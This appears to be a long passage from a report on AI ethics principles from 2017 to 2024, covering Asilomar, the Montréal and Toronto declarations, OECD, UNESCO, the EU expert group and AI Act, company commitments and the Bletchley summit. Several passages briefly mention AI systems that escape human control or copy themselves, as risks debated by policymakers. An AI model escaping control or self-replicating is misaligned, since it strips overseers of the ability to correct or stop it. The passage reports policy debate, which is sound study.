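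The only arms race the principles mention is in lethal autonomous weapons. Hibbard thought that economic and political races could also do great harm. In an economic race, the owners of large AI systems might become enormously rich while everyone who had lost a job to AI lived on subsistence payments. He pointed out that this could still count as sharing the benefits under principles 14 and 15. In a political race, parties and advertisers would use AI to manipulate opinion, and he feared that machines that talk with people from childhood could produce extreme conformity. The list also has no principle on a race between states to build the most capable general-purpose AI; principle 5 covers only the safety standards of "teams".

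Hibbard's main complaint was about secrecy. Principles 7 and 8 require an explanation after an AI system has caused harm or taken part in a court case, but he wanted developers to tell the public the purpose of every advanced system and how it works, because many of its effects would be too subtle for people to notice. Otherwise the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the ambiguous principles reasonably. He cited the Volkswagen scandal, in which trade-secret software hid cheating on emissions.

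The obvious objection is that openness would help malicious people build dangerous systems. Hibbard replied that they would still lack the necessary data, and that governments could detect them because they would use a lot of computing and electricity and their systems would have to interact with the world to learn. This reply assumes that dangerous systems will continue to be large and need a lot of data. If someone could copy a published method with few resources, Hibbard's proposal would help create the dangerous systems he expected governments to detect.

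He wrote that he and two colleagues who shared his view could have argued for a transparency principle at Asilomar if FLI had invited any of them. He declined to sign because a signature covered the whole list, so he could not endorse the parts he approved of while objecting to the omission.

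## Other sets of AI principles, 2017 to 2021, and who wrote them

Few people from outside research, technology companies and policy had a say in the Asilomar principles. Other organisers soon tried different methods. The Université de Montréal took a draft to public libraries before it published the Montréal Declaration (2018). The human rights organisations Amnesty International and Access Now led the writing of the Toronto Declaration. A state-backed institute in Beijing issued principles together with Chinese universities and companies. The OECD and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, each started with a group of experts and then sought governments' agreement.

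The table compares the five texts. Its last column covers superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual tasks as well as a person.

| Text | Convener | Who took part | How the text was settled | Long-term issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Declaration, May 2018 | Amnesty International and Access Now | A drafting committee, and more than 30 experts at a one-day session | The conveners led the drafting and others endorsed the result | Outside its subject |
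| Montréal Declaration, December 2018 | Université de Montréal | More than 500 people at workshops, and others online | A team of academics wrote the final version | No clause on AGI or superintelligence |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Universities, research institutes and companies | The institutions issued it jointly | Calls for research on the risks of both |
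| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | OECD | More than 50 experts, then governments | Governments agreed on it | Neither named |
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | UNESCO | 24 experts, a public consultation, then governments | Member states negotiated and adopted it | A sentence on human agency in the long term |

### What the Montréal workshops changed

On 2 and 3 November 2017, the Université de Montréal held a forum on the social effects of AI and presented a preliminary declaration at the end. The nine people who wrote the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had been at Asilomar that January, and Joëlle Pineau, a McGill University computer scientist who also directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal. The draft had one short principle for each of seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The group kept it simple so that the public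 could interpret it and add to it.

Between February and October 2018 the organisers ran 15 workshops, mostly in Québec. Some were three-hour discussions in public libraries and others lasted a whole day. Participants read a short story set in 2025, listed the ethical problems it raised and chose the most important. They then proposed measures that Québec could take by 2020 to prepare, and wrote a newspaper headline announcing one of them.

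One group of eight people in a Montréal library discussed self-driving cars. In their story, the cars travelled at 50 km/h in fenced lanes, and cyclists and pedestrians kept disrupting the lanes because they knew the cars would stop for them. The group discussed whether hackers could take over the traffic system, whether poor neighbourhoods would get worse service, and whether people could still travel on a whim. These questions interested them more than whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash, which is how experts often frame the ethics of such cars. The group's headline announced a course in public libraries on living with autonomous vehicles and taking part in the city's decisions about them.

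The final declaration has ten principles and about 60 more detailed provisions. Several of the changes match what participants had asked for.

| Subject | Draft of November 2017 | Final text of December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | One principle, mainly against discrimination | Separate principles on equity and on diversity |
| Privacy | People can see their data and the kinds of information an algorithm uses | People control how others collect, use and share their data, and must consent to profiling that would influence them |
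| Responsibility | Those involved in AI should minimise its risks | Only human beings can be responsible, and where time permits a person makes the final decision in serious matters |
| Environment | No principle | A principle on energy, waste and ecosystems |

Workshop participants had insisted that AI remain a tool and that people make the final decision when fundamental interests are at stake. They had also raised AI's environmental harms. Three researchers complained in a written submission that the draft seemed to take the sharing of personal data for granted, since it let people find out what happened to their data but not object to its collection. The drafters might have made some of these changes anyway, but especially on responsibility, the public discussions turned a platitude into a principle that a court or hospital could apply.

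### Who decided in Montréal

The Montréal declaration credits its writing to 18 people, nearly all of them academics. They describe it as the product of several rounds of deliberation rather than a record of what people said at the workshops. Unlike the guests at Asilomar, who could vote a sentence off the list, the 500 participants in Montréal had influence but no vote or other formal means of removing one.

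This arrangement let the drafters be more specific. Under the final text, public authorities must always have access to the code of algorithms, including private ones. Another provision would recognise people's activity on digital services as labour that creates value. These provisions would probably have failed under FLI's 90% rule, because FLI's guests included so many people from Google and DeepMind.

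The people who came were unrepresentative of Québec's population. The organisers recruited through universities, partner organisations, social media and libraries. Of the 218 participants whose education they recorded, 39 had doctorates and only five had gone no further than high school. Computing was the most common field of work. A few events reached other people. At a Haitian community centre, teenagers and retired people discussed a story about a smart refrigerator and talked about cooking as an act of affection, which had not come up when other groups discussed the same story.

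The organisers justified holding many small discussions partly with a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. If each member of a group has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. If each person has a 40% chance, the larger group does worse than the smaller one, and its majority is right about 2% of the time. The organisers accepted that people who talk to one another do not judge independently, but argued that discussion, with good information, makes each person more likely to be right, and that holding more sessions makes up for the small size of each group.

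But every group worked from the same draft and the same few stories, so adding groups could not correct an omission they all shared. It is also doubtful whether the theorem applies to questions such as how much privacy to give up for better medicine, which may have no correct answer for a majority to find.

Some members of the public asked whether the exercise was a vain university project, and whether writing ethical principles for AI amounted to approving of it. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who co-directed the project, later defended the consultation before a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that AI concerned everyone, that experts alone could not settle conflicts between values in a diverse society, and that people would not trust AI unless they had a part in the conversation. He added that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles", according to the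 transcript on openparliament.ca. The remark was a little awkward because Pineau, one of the project's 18 writers, worked at Facebook.

More than 2,200 citizens and 200 organisations have signed the *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, according to its entry in a collection of city AI policies by CIDOB, a Barcelona research centre. Outsiders can hold those organisations to what they signed, which they could not do with the individuals who signed the Asilomar list.

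### How superintelligence dropped out

The final Montréal text contains nothing on AGI, superintelligence or human extinction. This is surprising because Bengio helped draft both that text and the Asilomar list.

The organisers also ran an online questionnaire, in which some respondents raised the omitted subject of machines more capable than people without being asked about it. One thought that "eventually the AI is probably going to be smarter than the human" and wondered whether people should then have any input into some decisions. Another feared that if people stopped monitoring what machines did, they would forget how to manage their own affairs and become entirely dependent on them. When asked where institutions most needed to control AI, respondents mentioned health care most often, but research on AGI also came up. Because respondents chose to take part, their replies show that the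 concern existed but not how many people shared it.

The choice of stories did more to exclude the subject. All were set in 2025, seven years ahead, and involved a particular service such as a school, a courtroom or a delivery company. Participants could worry about an algorithm that recommended a prison sentence, but had little reason to discuss a system that resisted its designers. The organisers also told readers that most people still associated AI with conscious machines plotting to destroy humanity, and presented this as a film fantasy, far from the ordinary software already in their lives.

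The draft came closer to the subject than the final version. Its autonomy principle called for developers to control the autonomy of computer systems as well as foster human autonomy. The final principle covers only people's control over their own lives. Elsewhere, the final text does require that people can always verify whether a system is doing what its programmers intended, which is part of what researchers on loss of control want.

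The Montréal Declaration calls it prudent to restrict access to an algorithm when its misuse would endanger public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". Asilomar principle 21 instead ties precautions to expected impact. If there were a 1% chance that criminals would use a published program to kill a million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives. Principle 21 would call for serious precautions, but the Montréal provision would not apply because 1% is not a high probability.

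### Toronto and the use of existing law

The Toronto Declaration came from people who objected that human rights law already covered much of what new AI ethics principles were meant to establish. A committee of human rights activists and academics prepared a text, and on 15 May 2018 more than 30 experts from civil society, the public sector and universities spent a day drafting it together. The organisers launched it the next day at the opening of RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it immediately (Access Now, 2018).

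The declaration focuses on machine learning and on the rights to equality and non-discrimination. It sets out states' obligations under international law and companies' responsibilities, and it emphasises that people who suffer harm need a remedy. Access Now promoted it as unique in the debate because it rested on law that is already binding. The declaration itself is soft law, however. Governments are bound instead by the treaties they have ratified, and most human rights treaties bind companies only indirectly, through national law.

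Suppose a welfare agency uses a program that wrongly flags immigrants as likely fraudsters. A claimant could appeal to "human values" under the Asilomar list, whereas under the Toronto Declaration she can name a right, a government with a duty to protect it and, in many countries, a court. The declaration could be this concrete because it relied on law that governments had negotiated decades earlier and covered only harms that already had victims.

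The same method is less useful for dangers without precedent. A lawyer might argue that the right to life obliges states to prevent a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, but no court has ruled on what precautions that would require. The people at the drafting session had gathered to stop discrimination by systems already in use and had no reason to address that question.

### Beijing, the OECD and UNESCO

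The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published its principles on 25 May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The 15 principles cover research, use and governance. Much of the text resembles the Montréal Declaration, with clauses on privacy, fairness, diversity and employment.

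The last principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Another calls for international cooperation to avoid a malicious AI race. Chinese institutions had been almost absent from Asilomar, but within two and a half years some of China's leading AI institutions had endorsed principles that addressed two of the same concerns.

The Asilomar principles may have influenced the long-term clause, since FLI had published them in Chinese and a call to study superintelligence is more distinctive than a call for transparency. But Chinese researchers could have taken the idea from Bostrom's book or from the general discussion after AlphaGo. The clause was also easier to accept than Asilomar principle 23, because it calls for research and sets no condition on building anything.

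The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, began work on its AI principles with more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Governments then took over the text, and the 36 member countries and six others adopted it on 22 May 2019. The text contains five principles, on inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations to governments, on matters such as funding research and preparing workers for new jobs.

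Governments wanted a text they could apply to AI in general without obstructing an industry they hoped to attract, so the principles are broad. Under them, AI systems should be robust and safe throughout their lives, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. An official could apply this to a system that escapes human control only if she considered such an escape foreseeable. When governments revised the principles in 2024, after the arrival of ChatGPT, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They followed the same formal procedure as before, but by then they were much more worried about powerful models.

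UNESCO had the widest membership. In 2020 its director-general appointed 24 experts from different regions, who wrote a draft for public comment. Government representatives negotiated the text in 2021, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that November. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had left UNESCO and did not rejoin until 2023.

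The text became long because so many governments negotiated it. Besides values and principles, it has chapters on subjects such as gender, culture, education, health and the environment, many of which the Asilomar list does not mention. It also says AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Some states with extensive surveillance adopted it, perhaps because each government can decide whether its own surveillance counts as "mass".

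One passage in the recommendation does warn that AI could, in the long term, challenge people's sense of their own experience and agency. This concern is about human dignity and self-understanding, and a government could address it fully without doing anything about systems that might kill people or escape human control.

### What the counts of guidelines found

By 2019 there were enough sets of principles for researchers to compare them in bulk. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), searched the web systematically, collected 84 documents and sorted their contents by ethical principle. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half:

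- transparency, in 73
- justice and fairness, in 68
- avoiding harm, in 60
- responsibility, in 60
- privacy, in 47

Some of the agreement was only in wording. Jobin and colleagues found that documents using the same word differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who should act on it. Sustainability appeared in only 14 documents and solidarity in six. Dilhac had told the parliamentary committee that only Montréal's document contained a solidarity principle, which was a slight exaggeration.

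More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain. Companies and government agencies each produced a little over a fifth. African and South American countries had issued none of their own and took part only through international organisations.

Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center chose 36 prominent documents for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and grouped their contents under eight themes. Fairness appeared in all 36, and privacy and accountability in all but one. About a third called for attention to long-term effects, a category much wider than existential risk. A company's commitment to consider how its software will affect jobs in twenty years would also qualify. Because Fjeld and colleagues selected well-known documents, these figures describe what people were discussing, not everything that organisations had written.

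In the largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), Corrêa and colleagues examined 200 documents and identified 17 principles. The sample was more than twice the size of the previous one, but the results were similar. Transparency was again the most common principle, appearing in more than four-fifths of the documents, and about two-thirds of the documents came from North America and western Europe.

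These classifications make long-term issues hard to see. None of Jobin and colleagues' 11 principles concerns AGI or extinction, so a clause about either would be counted under another principle, such as avoiding harm. The Montréal team's comparison of seven documents from 2017 and 2018, including the Asilomar list and Google's principles, had the same problem. The team extracted 230 recommendations and assigned them to the seven values of its own draft, none of which fitted superintelligence. In the team's summary, the Asilomar principle that superintelligence should benefit all humanity appears under well-being, as support for sharing the gains from AI widely.

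In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines to see what they omitted. He found that about 80% of them covered accountability, privacy and fairness, but that AGI and existential threats were missing. The finding about omissions is too sweeping, because his sample included the Asilomar and Beijing principles, which both address risks from advanced AI. But it fits the other 20 documents much better, and it supports the view that Asilomar was unusual.

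He suggested that AGI was missing from the guidelines because computer scientists, who tend to think the idea far-fetched, had written most of them and philosophers had written few. The texts compared here suggest otherwise. AI researchers were prominent in both groups that named superintelligence, while the Montréal team, which included at least four philosophers, left it out.

### Whether wider participation pushed out the long term

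At first sight, the more people a convener consulted, the less its text dealt with superintelligence. FLI asked fewer than 150 guests and devoted five of its 23 principles to longer-term issues. The Montréal Declaration drew on consultations with more than 500 people, and UNESCO consulted the governments of 193 countries, but neither text has a clause on superintelligence. A plausible explanation is that people raise problems they know from experience, and few have experience of harm from superintelligent machines.

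Other cases count against this explanation. The Toronto meeting was much smaller than Asilomar and also left out the subject. The engineers' association IEEE involved several hundred people in *Ethically Aligned Design*, and the 2017 version has a chapter on AGI and superintelligence. A separate committee wrote each chapter, so the members who cared about superintelligence did not need to persuade the rest that it deserved space. A convener who wants broad participation and a place for an unpopular subject could copy that arrangement, but could not then claim, as FLI did, that nearly everyone supported each sentence.

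The conveners' purposes explain the pattern better than the number of participants does. FLI exists to reduce extreme risks and planned its Asilomar programme accordingly. Amnesty International and its partners wanted to fight discrimination. The Montréal organisers wanted a public debate about technology that people would soon encounter at school and at work, and the stories they used kept the discussion on that technology even when some respondents were looking further ahead.

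Six or seven texts are too few to separate these causes with confidence, especially because the organizers who invited more people also tended to have broader aims. A fairer test would have been to give half the Montréal workshops a story about a machine that its designers could no longer control, then compare what participants in each half asked for.

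## Whether principles changed policy and conduct

A chain of citations links the Asilomar principles to a binding law, the European Union's AI Act of 2024. In 2018 a European group of academics used the principles as one of six sources for a short list of ethical principles. An expert group appointed by the European Commission incorporated that list into its 2019 guidelines, which the Act cites. Almost nothing that distinguished the Asilomar principles from other such lists reached the Act by this route.

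### From 47 principles to a law

The academics belonged to AI4People, a project that the European institute Atomium launched in February 2018 under the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. They thought another list of principles written from scratch would be redundant, so their paper, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), merged six existing ones: the Asilomar list, the Montréal draft, the IEEE's principles, and texts by a European Commission ethics advisory group, a House of Lords committee and the Partnership on AI.

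Of the 47 principles counted, 18 came from Asilomar, more than from any other source, even though its five research principles were excluded as matters for academia and industry. Principle 5, on races between developers, was therefore dropped at the first step.

They sorted the 47 under four headings from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (letting people decide for themselves) and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which means people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. They thought these five captured the meaning of all 47.

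Lists of AI principles agree only at a very general level. Floridi and colleagues mention Asilomar principle 22, on self-improving systems, as an example of avoiding harm, in the same passage as privacy. An engineer who read only their five headings would not learn that self-improvement needs special precautions. Merging lists keeps what they share, so a demand that appears in only one list is the most likely to be lost.

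The Commission had set up its own group of 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, in June 2018. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out three weeks after the AI4People article. The group adopted the same five principles, credited AI4People with proposing and justifying them, and named the Asilomar list in a footnote. Floridi, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi worked on both texts, and Rossi had also helped to organise the Asilomar conference. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of FLI, was also a member of the expert group.

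The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final version of 8 April 2019 has four principles because the experts dropped beneficence, under which AI4People had put Asilomar's "common good". They derived seven requirements from these principles, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability, and turned each requirement into questions for developers. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the questions were meant to stop companies from treating the guidelines as a publicity exercise.

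Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7* reproduces the AI Act's statement that the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, "should also take into account" the experts' guidelines. A recital explains a law's purpose but imposes no duty of its own, so the citation alone would be modest evidence of influence.

The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act is better evidence. In it, the Commission wrote that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The Act's articles on data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness closely match requirements in the guidelines.

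The guidelines probably influenced the Act's content more than the decision to legislate. Ursula von der Leyen had promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office as Commission president, so some law was likely anyway. The Commission also did not do everything its advisers wanted. After it published a policy paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained that it had failed to listen to its own experts (Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*).

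The first step in this chain of influence is the weakest, because Floridi and his colleagues would very likely have reached the same five headings without FLI's conference. They would still have had five other lists and the four principles of medical ethics to draw on.

### How the red lines disappeared

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the expert group and has given the fullest account of what it cut. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held several workshops and proposed bans on research into autonomous weapons, on scoring citizens, on automated facial identification, and on covert AI systems.

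According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed from the whole document. They succeeded, and the word "non-negotiable" was also removed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC attributed the deletion mainly to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

In slides prepared that March, Metzinger (2019) divided the 52 members into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, half the group, because they included the lobbying associations.

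Metzinger and Pachl had both lost the argument, and nobody from the companies gave a competing account. The published text supports their main point, though Metzinger slightly overstated it by saying that the text contained no non-negotiable principles. Smuha quotes a passage that treats certain rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. Under another passage, a system that requires an ethically unacceptable trade-off should not go ahead in its existing form. The experts removed a list of unacceptable uses, and without it a company can decide for itself that its trade-offs are acceptable.

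The subjects of the four red lines remained in the guidelines as "critical concerns", and three of them later led to binding rules. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes the bans and the disclosure duty listed in the table.

| Proposed red line | Guidelines of 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A concern | Banned, as "social scoring" |
| Automated identification by face | A concern | Some kinds of biometric surveillance banned |
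| AI systems in disguise | A concern | People must know when they are dealing with an AI system |
| Autonomous weapons | A concern | Military systems exempt |

By keeping the red lines out of a voluntary text, companies therefore delayed them for only a few years. The experts helped to bring them back in a second report, in June 2019, when they asked the Commission to explore binding rules on the critical concerns. Elected politicians, unlike a group working by consensus, could then impose a ban over a company's objections.

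### How long-term risk disappeared

The group also removed a section on long-term risks, though here the opposition came mainly from outside industry. Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might eventually become intelligent enough to escape human control, or might develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger conceded that this was very unlikely but argued that the group should not ignore it. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. Floridi had earlier led the project that used Asilomar as a source, and long-term risk was one of Asilomar's main subjects.

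Smuha confirms how bitter the dispute was, though she does not mention the threat. The members argued most about artificial general intelligence and machines that make moral judgements, and they were still debating both in the last hour of their last meeting. Nearly everyone accepted that long-term risks mattered, but they disagreed on whether these possibilities were realistic enough to count as such risks. The disagreement did not divide members by employer. Only a footnote survived, recording that some members took such scenarios seriously while "many others consider this unrealistic".

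The decision rule made this outcome likely. The group had to adopt its text by consensus if possible, and Smuha argues that this prevented any one kind of participant from imposing its views. But consensus also favours members who want to remove a sentence. If, for example, 40 of the 52 members want a warning about superintelligence and 12 will not sign a document that contains one, the 40 must either give up the warning or risk losing the document. Metzinger chose not to risk the document, and no member used the right to publish a dissenting opinion.

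In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019) shares his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He had helped Metzinger with passages that the group writing the guidelines did not use.

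The AI Act eventually addressed long-term risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists the dangers the Act identifies in general-purpose models, including failures of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Companies that provide the most capable models must assess and reduce such risks. Asilomar principles 10 and 22 raise similar concerns.

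The lawmakers credited this list to "international approaches", without naming the expert group or Asilomar. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for such models. Lawmakers added them later, while ChatGPT was making general-purpose systems famous and governments were starting to discuss the most capable ones with each other. The Asilomar signatories may have helped to make the subject respectable in those discussions, but it did not enter the law through the chain of citations that includes AI4People.

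### Borrowed and shared wording

In August 2018, California's legislature adopted a concurrent resolution, ACR 215, supporting the 23 Asilomar principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. A 2023 resolution, ACR 96, includes all 23 principles word for word in the text posted on LegiScan, a legislation database.

The resolutions cite their source, so the influence is documented, but they required almost nothing. A concurrent resolution does not go to the governor for signature and creates no legal duty. Companies did not have to test their models, state agencies did not have to write rules, and judges could not fine anyone for ignoring the principles. By contrast, SB 53, the law California passed in 2025 on the most capable models, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, with civil penalties if they do not.

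It is harder to judge whether the Asilomar principles influenced the OpenAI Charter, published in April 2018. The Charter commits OpenAI to making sure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and Asilomar principle 23 requires superintelligence to be for "the benefit of all humanity". Both texts also include warnings against letting competition compromise safety. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and other leading figures at OpenAI had attended the Asilomar conference 15 months before the Charter was published.

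But OpenAI had announced its wish to "benefit humanity as a whole" at its launch in December 2015, more than a year before the conference. The Charter does not cite the Asilomar principles, and OpenAI said it had refined the Charter's strategy over two years with advice from inside and outside the company. Either group could have borrowed the shared phrases from the other, or both could have picked them up from the same conversations.

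In the Charter's most distinctive promise, OpenAI commits to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety, and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Asilomar principles contain no equivalent promise, and their principle 5 is far less specific. OpenAI would still decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to AGI, so an executive who did not want to stop competing could dispute either point.

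### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing" in Brussels, which he defines as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Times Higher Education reported his wider accusation that technology firms funded academic work on ethics for the same purpose, and he urged universities to take the debate away from the companies. He had an interest of his own, since he wanted 12.5% of Europe's planned investment to go to an ethics hub and a network of universities.

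There is some evidence that drafting principles delayed work on regulation. The expert group also had to advise on regulation, but in November 2018 it suspended that discussion for fear of missing the deadline for the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta observe that the pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws.

Smuha rejects the charge, arguing that critics who wanted a law were blaming the wrong people, because the Commission had asked the experts for non-binding guidelines. The experts stated in the guidelines that they did not intend them to replace regulation. Many European laws already applied to AI, and nobody had promised to hold off on new ones. In their second report, the experts called on the Commission to consider compulsory audits and advance checks for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

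She answers the claim that the guidelines were a substitute for law, but says less about the motives of the companies that took part, which may have hoped for such a substitute. If they did, they failed in Europe, because the Commission used the guidelines to write binding requirements for companies. Even Metzinger later told the magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe's basic idea was right, and that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point against American and Chinese products.

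In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark criticized the assumptions behind seven prominent statements of values for AI and machine learning. The statements treated ethics mainly as a matter of good design, supervised by experts, an assumption the Asilomar list shares. They covered how to build a system well but seldom whether to build it at all, so a company can follow such a statement sincerely and never consider dropping a product.

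### Whether a code changes what developers do

AI4People's borrowing from medicine drew an objection from Brent Mittelstadt, one of Floridi's colleagues at Oxford. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), he argued that the four medical principles work because of the profession around them, and that AI development lacks four things that medicine has:

- **A shared aim and a duty to the people affected.** A doctor's first obligation is to the patient. A developer works for an employer whose interests may conflict with those of users.
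- **A long professional history.** Doctors have built up detailed norms about what good practice means, while AI developers come from many disciplines and have no equivalent tradition.
- **Tested ways of turning principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees and established procedures for consent.
- **Accountability.** A doctor can lose her licence or face a malpractice suit.

Suppose a doctor and a programmer both believe in "do no harm", and their managers tell them to skip a safety check. The doctor can point to a written standard, a regulator and the risk of losing her career, while the programmer has only the principle. Mittelstadt's argument also gives reason to expect more from principles once lawmakers add the missing accountability, as the EU did for high-risk systems.

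*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, directly tested whether a code affects decisions. The ACM, the largest association of computing professionals, had just updated its code. In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers read 11 short stories, each ending in an ethical decision about software. The researchers told some participants to consider the code when they answered, gave the others no such instruction, and found no observable difference between the two groups' decisions.

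The result is a reason to doubt that publishing principles will change behaviour, but it does not prove that codes are useless. If the 168 participants were evenly divided, chance could produce a gap of about 15 percentage points on any one story, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on a particular kind of decision. It would probably have caught a consistent effect across all 11 stories. The participants also answered on their own, about invented cases, soon after seeing the code. In a company, a code may work by giving employees something to quote when they disagree with a manager, which the experiment did not test.

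Defenders of principles mostly concede that a list is not enough. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Jess Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge treat principles as a useful starting point and argue that the next task is to decide what to do when they conflict. For example, a hospital that uses patients' records to improve diagnosis may serve beneficence but damage privacy.

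In a report for the Nuffield Foundation that year, Whittlestone and others distinguished three kinds of conflict between values. In a true dilemma, the hospital cannot have more of one value without losing some of the other. In a practical dilemma, it cannot do so with present technology, but researchers might find a way to learn from records without exposing them. In a false dilemma, it already has an option that serves both values, such as asking patients for consent. A true dilemma calls for a public decision about priorities, a practical one for research money, and a false one for a better choice of options.

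This is a good answer to people who would abandon principles altogether, but a weaker one to Mittelstadt, because a company may analyse a conflict carefully and still resolve it in favour of its profits.

### What companies did with their own promises

Google is the clearest case of a company whose principles influenced a decision and then gave way. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, an American military programme. Belfield recounts that some 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in April. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, including a promise not to build AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked the certifications for parts of the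 contract.

Google employees protested before the company published its principles, so their threat to make trouble or leave probably influenced the company more than the wording of the principles did. The principles gave employees a public standard to hold the company to. In February 2025, Google removed its promises not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. No regulator could object, because the company had made these promises only to the public.

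*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) divided the eight commitments of 2023 into specific actions and scored 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in 2024, on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

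A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company with excellent security might score badly because it keeps its defences secret from thieves. A high score may overstate the effect of a promise, because the company may already have been doing the work and the study has no comparison group of similar companies that made no promise. The study therefore recommends that companies disclose how they are meeting their public commitments, in a form that outsiders can verify.

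## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023 and 2024

The European Commission's experts had reduced long-term risk to a footnote in 2019, but it was a main subject of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to decide in advance what would make them stop developing a model.

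*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a House of Lords committee proposed a British summit on the ethical use of AI in 2018, five years before Bletchley. The committee thought AI's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more people doubted that Britain could leave AI to its existing regulators.

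Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set out his priorities in a speech six days before the summit. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reports that he told people not to lose sleep over existential risk, but said that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised. He wanted the first international statement on the nature of such risks. The summit also let him act on AI without legislating. He refused to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

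### The guests and the subject

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 universities and civil society organisations, and seven international organisations as confirmed guests. Half of the industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The guest list includes the European Commission but only six of the EU's 27 member states. It also includes FLI, Open Philanthropy, and critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade unions.

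China's invitation was controversial. One defender quoted by UKTN (2023) said they would have been much more concerned if "the second-largest AI power on Earth" had stayed away. The Chinese government attended, along with Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

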